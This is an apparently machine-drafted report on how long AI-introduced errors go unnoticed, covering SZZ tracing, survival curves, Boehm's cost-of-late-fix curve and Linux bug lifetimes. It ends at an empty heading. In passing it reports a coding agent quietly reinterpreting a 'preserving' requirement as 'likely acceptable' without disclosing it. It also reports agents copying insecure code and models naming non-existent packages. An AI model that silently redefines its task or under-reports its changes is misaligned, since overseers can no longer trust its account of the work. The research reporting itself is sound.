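# How Long AI-Introduced Errors Go Undetected in Code, Requirements, Specifications and Datasets

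## What detection latency is and how it is measured

Detection latency is the time from the change that put an error into an artifact to the moment someone recognises it as an error. The idea comes from software engineering, where a fault can go unnoticed in a program for years, but it applies to any document or dataset that people keep using. AI tools, including coding agents, now write much of that material. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests on its own. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents at work every day, and a Google figure that agents generate 75% of the company's new code.

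How long errors introduced by AI tools go unnoticed is hard to measure, because almost no record includes all the dates needed.

### Four dates

An error's history has four dates: when it is introduced, when it becomes able to cause harm, when somebody recognises it, and when somebody fixes it. Detection latency is the time from introduction to recognition, and fix lag is the time from recognition to fix.

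*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a dated case from Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. A contributor changed Pytest to recognise a virtual environment, the isolated folder that holds a project's installed packages, by looking for a standard marker file. The pull request (a proposed set of changes) passed review, and a maintainer merged it on day 0. Environments made by conda, a widely used package manager, do not contain that file, so Pytest began collecting test files from the packages installed in them. Users had reported the breakage by day 23, and a second pull request fixed it on day 25. The latency was therefore at most 23 days, and the fix lag was about two. The harm could have begun as soon as someone ran the new code in a conda environment, but nobody logged when that first happened.

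A fault can enter the code well before it causes a failure. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, found four such bugs while studying 79 fixes to Java code. In each, an early commit (a saved change in a project's version history) contained a dormant fault, and a later commit triggered it by changing how other code used the faulty part. The same test with the same input passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. Latency is measured from the early commit, although users were exposed to the bug only from the later one.

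Some errors cannot be dated to a change in the code. If an outside service changes its interface, for example, code that used to be correct can fail without being edited. Researchers call these extrinsic bugs, and *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) had to sort them out by hand because the version history contains no change that introduced them. *InEx-Bug* (2026) cites earlier work that put them at 9–21% of the bugs in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project. Their latency has to be measured from what *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) describes as the first-failing moment, which version control does not record either. A study that attributed these failures to the code's author, human or model, would overcount that author's errors.

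The usual sources each hold some of the dates:

| Record | Introduced | First able to cause harm | Recognised | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Only after tracing | No | No | Yes |
| Issue tracker | Sometimes, as an affected version | Rarely | Date of the report | Date of closing |
| Security advisory | Sometimes, as affected versions | No | Publication, often later than discovery | Usually, as a patched version |
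| Project cost record | Phase of the project | No | Phase of the project | Effort, sometimes a date |
| Audit | Only if old versions survive | No | Date of the audit | Later, if at all |
| Experiment with known errors | Yes | By design | Yes, if anyone notices | Sometimes |

Bug reports are often incomplete or mislabelled. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) found that the share of defects whose report named an affected version ranged from 14% to 93% across 19 Apache projects. *InEx-Bug* cites a finding that about a third of the reports marked as bugs were really feature requests, restructuring work or non-issues.

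Many datasets link the change that introduced an error directly to its fix, without recording when the error was reported. Patel and colleagues collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second repairs a defect from the first. The median gap was 88 days, the mean 158 and the longest 1,215. Each figure includes both detection latency and fix lag, and subtracting a typical fix lag would not reliably separate them because fix lag varies widely. They also examined 947 fixed bugs in Django, a Python web framework, and found a median of 5.3 days from report to fix. But 22% of the bugs took more than a month, and the median within that group was 121 days. A long gap between introduction and repair may therefore mean that nobody noticed the error, or that people knew about it but had no time to fix it.

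### Why long life matters

This report covers four kinds of artifact. A codebase is the source code behind a program. Requirements state in ordinary language what a system must do, and a formal specification states it in a logical language that a computer can check. A dataset is a collection of records, often labeled, that people use to draw conclusions or train models.

People keep code, requirements, specifications and datasets for years and build on them, mostly without rereading them. This multiplies the damage from an error and also makes the error harder to detect, because later work tends to agree with it and so removes the mismatch that might have revealed it. If programmers faithfully implement a wrong requirement, the tests they write will pass. A proof of a misstated theorem still passes a proof checker, and a model trained on wrong labels scores well when tested on labels that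 are wrong in the same way.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors build up in code when coding agents extend their own earlier work. Ten agents developed 73 software features in two to ten stages, with hidden tests after every stage whose results the agents were not told. Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a stage that had passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that had failed. Defects carried over from earlier stages were present in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. No person looked at the code between stages, so these figures describe unsupervised work, where only the agent can shorten the latency.

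### How AI assistance lets errors in

The most common worry is the unstated assumption. For example, someone asks a model to "clean up" a customer table, and the model deletes every row with a blank field when the person wanted the blanks filled in. An agent has to guess whatever it doesn't ask about. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) created such gaps on purpose in 750 clear programming tasks by removing the goal, removing a technical premise or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The best of eleven agents raised about two-thirds of the missing premises in its first reply.

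An agent can also make an assumption where the instruction leaves little room for one. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent working on a Python library for converting data. The task required new input to repair failed fields "while preserving structured fields". The agent first considered a design that did this, but then chose one that let new data overwrite good fields, calling this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. Without those two tests, it would have been accepted with a reinterpretation that only the agent knew about.

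Invented references are easier to count. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked every software package they named against the public registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist. Most such errors should have a very short latency because the installation fails. But if an attacker registers the invented name, the installation succeeds with no visible error. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least one of them carried malware.

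New text may also be correct on its own but wrong for its surroundings. For example, a model might add a function that returns a price in cents to a program whose other functions all expect euros. Each part passes inspection alone because the error is only in how they fit together. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 72 studies, also lists a milder form, in which code ignores a team's naming and style and is therefore harder to maintain.

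AI agents can also copy errors from existing code. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository. In one version, a neighbouring function checks that an index stays within bounds, and in the other the check is missing. The share of secure implementations averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge does not explain much of the copying. An older study, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), shows a model copying from its training data instead. GPT-3.5, asked to complete a passage with a known history, reproduced the original faulty call. The latency of a copied error is measured from when the copy is made, even though the original has already gone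 unnoticed for years.

Finally, people accept plausible output without checking it carefully enough. The news site LWN reported that a language model wrote all of a patch in version 6.15 of the Linux kernel, including its description, though the patch was credited to the developer Sasha Levin. The patch removed a small performance marker, `__read_mostly`, and the description didn't mention the removal. The maintainer who took the patch, commenting as nevets (2025), wrote that he missed this because he thought Levin had written the code, and Levin would have mentioned dropping the marker. He judged the removal probably harmless. Trusting Levin's name was a reasonable shortcut when developers wrote the patches credited to them.

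### Tracing an error to its source

To compute a latency from a project's history one needs the introducing change, and the standard way to find it is SZZ, a family of algorithms with the initials of its inventors. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, start from the repair and work backwards:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, usually because its message cites a bug number, and check the match against the bug database.
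2. Compare the file before and after the fix, and list the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. For each of those lines, look up the commit that last touched it. Version-control systems have a command for this, called "annotate" in the older system CVS and "blame" in Git.
4. Set aside commits made after the bug report, which cannot have caused the failure in it. The original method keeps such a commit only if it was itself an attempted fix or is a plausible cause of some other bug.

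Their worked example is bug 42233, whose fix changed lines 20 and 40 of a file and deleted line 60. Line 20 dated from 12 February 2003, line 40 from 23 May and line 60 from 10 June. A user had reported the bug on 3 April, so only the February commit could have introduced it, and line 20 does contain a division by zero. The latency from commit to report is 50 days.

Every step introduces errors. In the first, the study could link only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% of those in Mozilla to a commit, so latency could not be computed for about half of them. Other studies identify fixes by words in the commit message instead of bug numbers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which compares the pull requests of agents and people, treats any commit whose message contains a word such as "bug", "crash" or "fix" as a bug fix and then applies SZZ. This method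 would count a commit with the message "fix typo in comment" as a bug fix.

The third step has a deeper problem, because it assumes that the lines a fix removes are the lines that were wrong. This assumption fails for errors of omission. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails to validate its input. The fix adds a check and deletes nothing, so there is no old line to trace. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for the Linux kernel showing that 17.47% of bug fixes change or delete no existing line, and that in another 7.20% the introducing change is in a different file from the fix. Any method that relies on blame therefore cannot find the introducing change in nearly a quarter of cases.

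Even when tracing finds an origin for an error, the measured latency can be too long or too short, and these mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a developer renames a function and forgets to update one call to it. The fix corrects the call, and blame leads to whoever first wrote that call, perhaps years before the renaming, so the measured latency is too long. If someone has re-indented a faulty line since it was introduced, blame stops at the re-indentation and the measured latency is too short.

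This matters more than usual for AI-introduced errors. Gao and colleagues report a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases the hardest faults in generated code to diagnose. Fixing an omitted edge case often means only adding a few lines, so the errors most likely to last are among those SZZ is most likely to miss. Outside code, the problem is the same or worse. Version history can show who entered a wrong label if someone kept the old versions, but a missing requirement has no line to trace.

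Tracing has recently become much more accurate. On a set of Linux fixes whose developers had named the introducing commit, Risse and Böhme measured an F1 score of 0.54 for the original algorithm (F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of true sources found, and 1 is perfect). The best method of 2025 reached 0.64, and their own, in which an agent searches the history of the affected files, reached 0.81. Kondo and colleagues gave an agent a whole repository and a plain request. It scored 0.771 on their Java cases, then 0.938 after they corrected wrong reference answers and removed ambiguous cases. Most published latencies still depend on the older tracing methods.

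### Survival curves

Accurate dates for detected errors don't account for errors that nobody has found. Survival analysis, which medicine uses for patients still alive when a trial ends, partly addresses this problem. A survival curve shows the share of errors still undetected at each age. An error still undetected when observation stops is right-censored, meaning its latency is known only to be at least as long as the observation period for that error.

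Suppose ten errors enter a project, and a researcher has a list of all ten. Developers find two at month 1, one at month 2 and one at month 4. Two were last observed, still undetected, at month 3, say because the project dropped the files they were in. The other four were still undetected when the study closed at month 6. The usual estimate of the curve, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies together the shares that get through each month of discovery:

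$$\hat{S}(t)=\prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of errors found at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ the number still undetected and under observation just before it.

| Month | Undetected and under observation | Found | Last observed | Estimated share undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.70 |
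| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.56 |

The two errors that dropped out at month 3 count in the calculation only while they were under observation. Five errors were still under observation at month 4, so the single discovery that month lowers the curve by a fifth of its height.

The four errors that developers found took 1, 1, 2 and 4 months to detect, an average of 2. But an estimated 56% of all the errors were still undetected at month 6. The curve never falls to one half, so the median latency is known only to exceed six months. Averaging only the closed tickets would therefore badly understate the typical latency. The estimate assumes that errors which dropped out were as likely to be found later as those that stayed. If the team dropped the files containing them because those files kept causing problems, the errors were probably closer to discovery than most,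 and 56% is too high.

Researchers often use a hazard ratio to compare two groups, such as errors from models and errors from people. The hazard is the rate at which undetected errors are found at a given age. A ratio of 0.5 means that, at any age, undetected errors in the first group are found at half the rate of those in the second. Using a single ratio assumes that this proportion is the same at every age, which it may not be. The interpretation also depends on which event is measured. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applies these tools to agent-attributed code, meaning code whose version-control record carries a signal that an AI tool wrote it. However, it measures the time until a line is next modified, and a line may go unmodified because it works or because nobody has found what is wrong with it.

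### The errors missing from the record

In the ten-error example, the researcher had a list of the undiscovered errors, which real projects almost never have. A bug database would contain only the four discovered errors. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it is worse than censoring because a truncated error is missing from the data entirely, while a censored error is included with an incomplete latency. If the researcher repeats the calculation using only the four recorded errors, the curve drops to 0.5 at month 1, 0.25 at month 2 and zero at month 4, so every error in the project seems to have been found within four months.

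Truncation affects recent work the most. An error introduced last month can be in today's database only if someone found it within a month, while one introduced ten years ago could have been found at any time since. The pairs that Patel and colleagues collected all fall between 2021 and 2026, and a pair exists only if someone wrote the fix, so their median of 88 days leaves out slower errors that have not yet been fixed. Because nearly all code from AI agents is recent, its recorded latencies will look short beside those from an old project such as the Linux kernel, where some bugs have lasted for years, whether or not its errors are actually found sooner.

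Falessi and colleagues studied late-discovered defects in 19 Apache projects, with more than 4,000 defects and 600 releases. They call a defect dormant if it is discovered several releases after it was introduced, and code "snoring" if it is recorded as clean only because all its defects are still dormant. One file in the BookKeeper project looked clean in releases seven and eight in data compiled at that point. After release 11, when a defect had been discovered, the file was counted as defective in both releases. Defect-prediction models trained on the earlier labels missed more of the faulty code.

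*On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, 2020) tested the remedy of discarding the most recent releases, which have the most undiscovered defects, and found that it helped. Falessi and colleagues found that excluding the latest release's supposedly defect-free code raised several accuracy measures by about 30%, but excluding more releases eventually did harm because the remaining data were old and scarce. The remedy is almost useless for AI-written code at present, because dropping the recent years would remove most of that code.

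A count of the errors found doesn't show how many were there to find. One way to estimate the total is to plant known errors. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a document and reviewers find 15 of them through their normal checks. Their catch rate (the share of the errors present that a check finds) is 75%. If they also found 30 genuine errors, there were probably about 40, so about ten remain. Planting errors also establishes when they were introduced. The estimate is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones, and people who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones.

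Hidden tests serve a similar purpose for errors that arise naturally. Wang and colleagues could report that agents overlooked 94.9% of earlier failures because the tests logged every failed stage, whether or not the agent noticed it. Patel and colleagues used defects that developers had eventually found, and tested whether an agent given the original task would avoid them. Across eleven models, the agents completed the task 60.7% of the time, but completed it and avoided the known defect only 14.8% of the time. This measures prevention rather than latency, and the sample still omits errors that were harder to find and that nobody has found.

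The other way is to audit the whole artifact later, or a random sample of it, whether or not anyone has complained. This can find errors missing from the ordinary record, and if old versions survive, it may be possible to date them. However, an audit can miss errors too, and a partial one gives only a minimum count. Kondo and colleagues re-examined only the 22 of their 79 reference answers that the agent had disagreed with at least once, and found seven wrong. They left the other 57 as they were.

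## Project records on the cost of late fixes

Software engineers have long held that errors found late take a lot of effort to fix, and more the later they are found. This view rests on project records in which developers log the phase where an error arose, the phase where someone removed it and the effort this took. The records give detection latency only roughly, because phases vary in length. "From requirements to system test" might mean three weeks on one project and three years on another. But they are the main source on how the effort of fixing an error changes with delay, and many arguments for checking early depend on them.

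### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm, of the defence contractor TRW, first reported in 1976 a curve showing that the relative cost of fixing an error rises in later project phases. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the curve famous. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) said the curve came from results at TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs, and explained the rise by rework. A team that discovers a requirements problem during testing has to redo and retest design, code, documentation and training material that it had already finished. He also argued that most errors in large systems are made before coding begins, so much of what companies spend on testing and maintenance goes on those early errors.

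Steve McConnell's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) has the clearest account of why late fixes take more work. A few early decisions support many later ones, so changing one sentence in a requirements document can force changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual. His example is a team that thinks it is 30 days from shipping and saves time by building printing into the module that draws the screen. Three months later the product still hasn't shipped and early users dislike the printing. People have kept building on the shortcut, so the two functions are now entangled, and separating them is slow and risky.

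Published estimates of the increase vary widely. The highest that McConnell had seen, from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio, was 50 to 200 times for requirements defects that reached the field. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) gives estimates for systems such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. If a requirements error costs 1 unit to fix in the requirements phase, the paper estimates that it costs 3–8 units in design, 7–16 in manufacturing, 21–78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. These systems include hardware, and one of the three estimation methods used a hypothetical project. The estimate for operation is also imprecise, since its upper end is more than fifty times its lower end.

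Boehm himself later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as an early one, but that the factor is closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good architecture can reduce this factor even for large critical systems by keeping most fixes inside small, self-contained modules.

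O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes Kent Beck, a pioneer of agile development, who argued that a team should make each decision as late as it can if the cost of change rises slowly. If the cost rises steeply, he argued, his own method, Extreme Programming, is impossible.

### Where the numbers come from

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve, which they named the delayed issue effect. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's 1981 book or to related papers. They found nine sources based on real projects, four behind Boehm's curve and five later ones, though one of the later five seems to rest on a survey. None of the original four published its data points, and in two of them it is unclear whether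 "cost" means hours of work or money.

The later evidence has similar problems. Participants from IBM and Toshiba told a series of online workshops that defects in large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not provide the raw data. Menzies and colleagues also checked nine earlier estimates that Stecklein and colleagues had listed as the results of "studies". Only the estimate from Boehm's book was based on real project data. Four others were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, one was extrapolated from the defect counts of a single project, and two had no traceable source.

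Another popular set of ratios puts the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, a note posted online, traces these numbers to course notes from 1981, credited to an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". A much-copied chart cites this institute, but the newsletter Computer Things says the study behind the chart does not exist.

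Nobody can check the data behind the flatter findings either. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain noncritical kinds of defect took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Walker Royce described a million-line missile defence system in which design changes took about twice the effort of changes in implementation and testing, and costs in those later phases rose only slowly. Both sides cite a 1998 report from Hughes Aircraft. McConnell cites it for a tenfold rise in the effort of fixing requirements defects between requirements analysis and system testing. Menzies and colleagues cite its tables, which cover more than 66,000 defects, as evidence that the increase need not be exponential or even steady. Both readings could be correct, since McConnell's concerns requirements defects and that of Menzies and colleagues concerns defects from every phase.

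Belief that late fixes cost more is much stronger than the evidence for it. Menzies and colleagues asked professional developers about eleven supposed laws of software engineering. The developers most strongly supported the claim that requirements errors cost most to fix in production and least early on, though only 16 people rated it. In a review of their paper, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Wilson (2021) admitted that he had taught this claim for over twenty years. He checked the four undergraduate textbooks he still owned, and all four included it.

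### The test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on records from 171 commercial projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. Most were small; the median project had a team of six, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. All used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Developers using TSP plan their work in small tasks, review it themselves against a checklist, have colleagues inspect it, and log their time and defects with help from a coach.

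The logging was unusually careful. Developers timed each task with a stopwatch tool and subtracted interruptions, and a half-hour review by three people counted as 90 minutes. For every defect they recorded the phase it came from and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers then divided the time for each task by the number of defects that came out of it:

$$\text{time to fix a defect}=\frac{\text{time spent on the task}}{\text{number of defects recorded for it}}$$

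If reviewers find nine defects in a 90-minute review, each defect counts as 10 minutes of review time. "Time to fix" therefore includes looking for the error, repairing it and checking the repair.

The definition of the effect was strict. Issues had to be "very much more" difficult to resolve later, which meant that the cost $m_j$ in a later phase had to exceed the costs in all the earlier phases added together:

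$$m_j>\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}m_i$$

Suppose a fix takes 10 minutes in the first phase. For the condition to hold in each of the next four phases, the fix must take more than 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes respectively, so the minimum time doubles with each phase. Fix times of 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes would fail the condition at the third phase, even though the last fix takes four times as long as the first.

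For each phase of origin, the researchers tested whether the times for defects removed in different phases formed distinct groups. They counted a difference only if it was significant at 99% confidence and passed a threshold for size. Roughly, a randomly chosen defect from the slower group had to take longer than one from the faster group at least 60% of the time. They left out any combination of phases with fewer than 30 defects. These are some of the median times, in minutes:

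| Where the error arose | Earliest check reported | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The only difference that passed the tests was for planning errors, which took a median of 24 minutes to remove in unit testing, against 8 in requirements review and 11 in design inspection. This meets the strict definition, since 24 is more than 8 plus 11, but Menzies and colleagues dismissed it as "merely a factor of 3". Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, they found no increases close to those reported in the older literature, and they concluded that the data showed no evidence of the effect.

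They offered five untested explanations. The effect might be a relic of the punch-card era, it might occur in some projects but not others, or it might occur only in very large systems. Modern methods that expect teams to revise old work, or tools that make large programs easier to reorganise, might also have reduced it. They did not claim that the effect never occurs.

### How far the result reaches

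This is strong evidence against a general hundredfold increase, but much weaker evidence that delay adds no time. In all four groups with figures for integration testing, the median fix time in that phase was 1.4 to 2.5 times the median at the earliest check. For requirements errors, the slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes in requirements review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. Times varied so widely within each phase that a real but moderate rise could easily fail to reach statistical significance, particularly since the researchers tested each phase of origin separately.

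"Late" also means a fairly short delay in these projects. Half of them finished within 61 days, less than the 88-day median gap in Patel and colleagues' pull requests, so an error that a TSP team caught at the last moment would count as an early catch in many open-source projects. A program of 4,200 lines leaves little room for the pile-up that McConnell described.

The data stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues replied to this objection that Boehm's curve already showed a hundredfold rise in the cost of a fix before delivery on larger projects, so a real effect should have appeared in their records. That argument counts against Boehm's curve, but it doesn't establish the cost of fixing an error after other people have built on it for three years.

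The paper discloses that two of the four researchers, Nichols and Shull, worked for the institute that developed and promotes TSP. Nichols had also coached many of the teams. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result. Part of TSP's appeal is that it removes errors early, which matters less if late fixes are easy, but the researchers also suggest that disciplined methods may have kept late fixes from getting much harder, which would make TSP look good. The more serious problem is that these teams were unusual. They removed 44% of their defects before coding, and the study had no comparison group working in a looser way. The researchers make no claim about projects outside TSP. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, since it says that projects with fewer than 30 defects were excluded, but its summary statistics show that a quarter of the 171 projects had 28 or fewer.

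Every study of this kind, including Boehm's, compares errors fixed early with different errors fixed late, because the same error can't be fixed at both times. Boehm and Basili point out that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defect. Measured costs could therefore rise steeply only because the hardest errors survive longest, or stay flat despite a real cost of delay because the errors left at the end are trivial.

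A second set of TSP records suggests that fix time rises moderately the later a defect is detected. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes data from 45 projects with 35,367 logged defects, but analyses only the task and time logs. In a blog post, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (Shape of Code, 2021), Derek Jones plotted about 7,000 of the defects, all from one safety-critical software project. He fitted a curve in which fix time grows with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and detecting it. On that curve, an error detected four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one detected one phase later, and one detected nine phases later takes three times as long.

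Jones grouped the sub-phases by his own judgment and treated every step between phases as equal. He thinks a better model might change the shape of the curve but would probably leave the upward trend. His analysis covers a single project, and its records come from the same institute's repository as the 171 projects, so it is not fully independent evidence. Even so, a two- to threefold increase over the course of a project fits both analyses better than no increase, and far better than a hundredfold one.

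### Finding, repair and damage

People on both sides of this debate often misunderstand each other because "the cost of a late fix" can mean the cost of finding the error, the cost of repairing it, or the damage it causes. Suppose a billing program applies last year's tax rate and nobody notices for fourteen months. An accountant then spends two days comparing totals to find the error, and a programmer spends ten minutes changing the rate. The damage is fourteen months of wrong invoices and the resulting refunds and complaints. The TSP method would add the two days to the ten minutes and leave out the damage. The older ratios are harder to interpret because their sources variously measured cost as effort, calendar time or price.

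Finding errors early also takes time and effort, which advocates of early checking tend to forget. Jones notes on Shape of Code that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try out running software, and that some coding mistakes only show up when the parts are combined. Early checks can still be worth the effort. Nichols said in his published conversation with Jones that static analysis (automatic inspection of source code) did not slow initial development, because finding and fixing problems that way was much faster than dealing with them in testing. The time spent per error also depends on how many errors there are to find. The 90-minute review takes 10 minutes per defect if it finds nine, but 90 minutes if it finds only one.

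Repair costs seem to depend less on elapsed time than on how much other work relies on the error. This would explain most of the conflicting results. Royce's system was huge, but its architecture confined most changes to small modules, and the TSP projects were mostly too small to have much built on any one mistake. McConnell made the related point that delivering software in increments reduces later work based on a wrong requirement. Getting the fix to users can also cost far more than writing it. Jones noted that if an embedded device has no suitable connection, the customer may have to ship it back, or someone may have to visit the site.

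The damage a defect causes may be unrelated to how hard it is to fix. McConnell mentions two American space missions that failed in 1999 because of software errors, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could not be repaired by the time anyone noticed them. Damage is also very unevenly spread. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. Readers can infer almost nothing about those few defects from the median fix time of thousands, and Menzies and colleagues did not account for severity.

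### What cheap repair changes

All of these records predate coding agents, and the newest projects among them date from 2017. What follows about AI is therefore inference.

Repairs should take much less work with agents, which can quickly follow one changed requirement through hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests. The multiplier that McConnell described ought therefore to shrink inside a repository. It should shrink less where the things that depend on the error are elsewhere, such as in a customer's records or in a decision that somebody has already made. Someone also still has to check the repair, which can introduce a new error. Agents also make it faster to build on a mistake, so a team that adds a month's worth of code in a day could reach McConnell's tangle of printing and screen display within a week.

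The effect on the cost of finding errors is less clear. Machines can read code cheaply, but the agents in *FeatureArc* rarely noticed their own earlier errors while building on them, whereas those that Sun and colleagues asked for a review usually found the flaw. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that an AI reviewer only helps if someone tells it to review. Some errors would remain expensive to find even with a review. Boehm wrote that the usual trouble with requirements is wording that looks definite but allows conflicting interpretations, which people discover only much later. An agent can point out that a sentence has two readings, but somebody has to ask the customer which one was meant, even if an AI tool drafted the requirement.

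Making repair cheaper does not reduce the damage an error does before anyone notices it. In the billing example, an agent that makes the change in one minute instead of ten saves nine minutes, while a check that catches the wrong rate after one month instead of fourteen prevents thirteen months of wrong invoices. If AI tools do make repair nearly free, the case for checking early will rest mostly on damage, which decision models have to compare with the cost of the check. Early checks would still be worth paying for even if Boehm's curve were entirely wrong about repair, at least for errors that do harm while nobody notices them.

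## Bug histories of human-written software

The histories of open-source projects are the best evidence on how long errors go undetected in human-written code, and they give a baseline for judging AI-introduced errors. Much of this evidence concerns the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs servers, phones and cars. Most of the studies measure an error's lifetime, from the change that introduced it to the fix. That includes both the time until someone detects the error (detection latency) and the time from detection to the fix (fix lag).

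### Early Linux bugs

In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues ran twelve automatic checkers over 21 versions of the Linux kernel spanning seven years. Each checker looked for one kind of error, such as using memory after freeing it. They found about 1,000 bugs and could see the version where each one first appeared and the version where it was gone.

This design avoids much of the truncation problem, because a checker can find a bug that no developer has noticed. The lifetime estimate used 786 bugs, of which 363 were still in the last version. Allowing for those unfixed bugs, the mean lifetime was about 1.8 years and the median 1.25 years. The bugs in the last version were on average only about one year old, which is consistent with a longer mean lifetime because they had not yet been fixed.

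The researchers had shortened some of these lifetimes by sending several hundred bug reports to kernel developers. Treating the 95 bugs that disappeared around that time as censored raises the mean to 2.5 years and the median to 1.7. Both figures are probably too high, since developers would have found some of the 95 anyway. The versions were typically about four months apart, so the study missed bugs that appeared and disappeared between versions. The checkers catch only fairly simple coding errors, not wrong assumptions about what a user wanted.

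### A count of 125,183 fixes

Linux kernel developers now have a convention that a commit fixing a bug can include a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced the bug, which removes much of the guesswork from tracing. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected every such tag from April 2005, when Linux moved to Git, to January 2026, yielding 125,183 pairs of bug-introducing and bug-fixing commits. The mean bug lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years; 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

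Developers fixed 57% of these bugs within a year. The figures imply that they then fixed about a quarter of the remaining bugs each year for the next four years, and about a fifth each year for the five after that. The true rates must be lower, because the data omit bugs that nobody has found. An error that isn't fixed in its first year seems likely to last for several more.

Lifetimes varied a lot by type of bug:

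| Type | What goes wrong | Bugs | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | The result depends on the exact timing of two operations | 1,188 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Integer overflow | A number grows too large for its storage | 298 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Use-after-free | Code uses memory it has already given back | 2,963 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Memory leak | Code never gives memory back | 2,846 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
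| Null dereference | Code follows a pointer that leads nowhere | 4,931 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Deadlock | Two operations wait for each other forever | 1,683 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Bug lifetimes also varied by part of the kernel. Bugs lasted an average of 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN, a network used in vehicles and industrial machines, and 4.0 years in the code for SCTP, a rarely used internet protocol. The average was 1.4 years in graphics code and 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel.

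These breakdowns are rough. Qu assigned types by keywords in commit messages, which left more than half of the bugs unclassified. Only about 28% of the commits that mention "fix" carry the tag, though many of the others may not fix bugs. Qu thinks the tagged bugs tend to be more serious.

Race conditions seem to last a long time almost entirely because they go undetected. *SoK* (2026) followed 6,946 kernel bugs found by syzbot, which fuzzes the kernel by feeding it unusual inputs until something crashes. The median time from first crash to patch was 35 days, and races were among the quickest to fix. The two samples differ, since syzbot's races are ones a machine had managed to trigger, but they suggest that developers can fix a race quickly once they have seen it happen.

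### The netfilter leak

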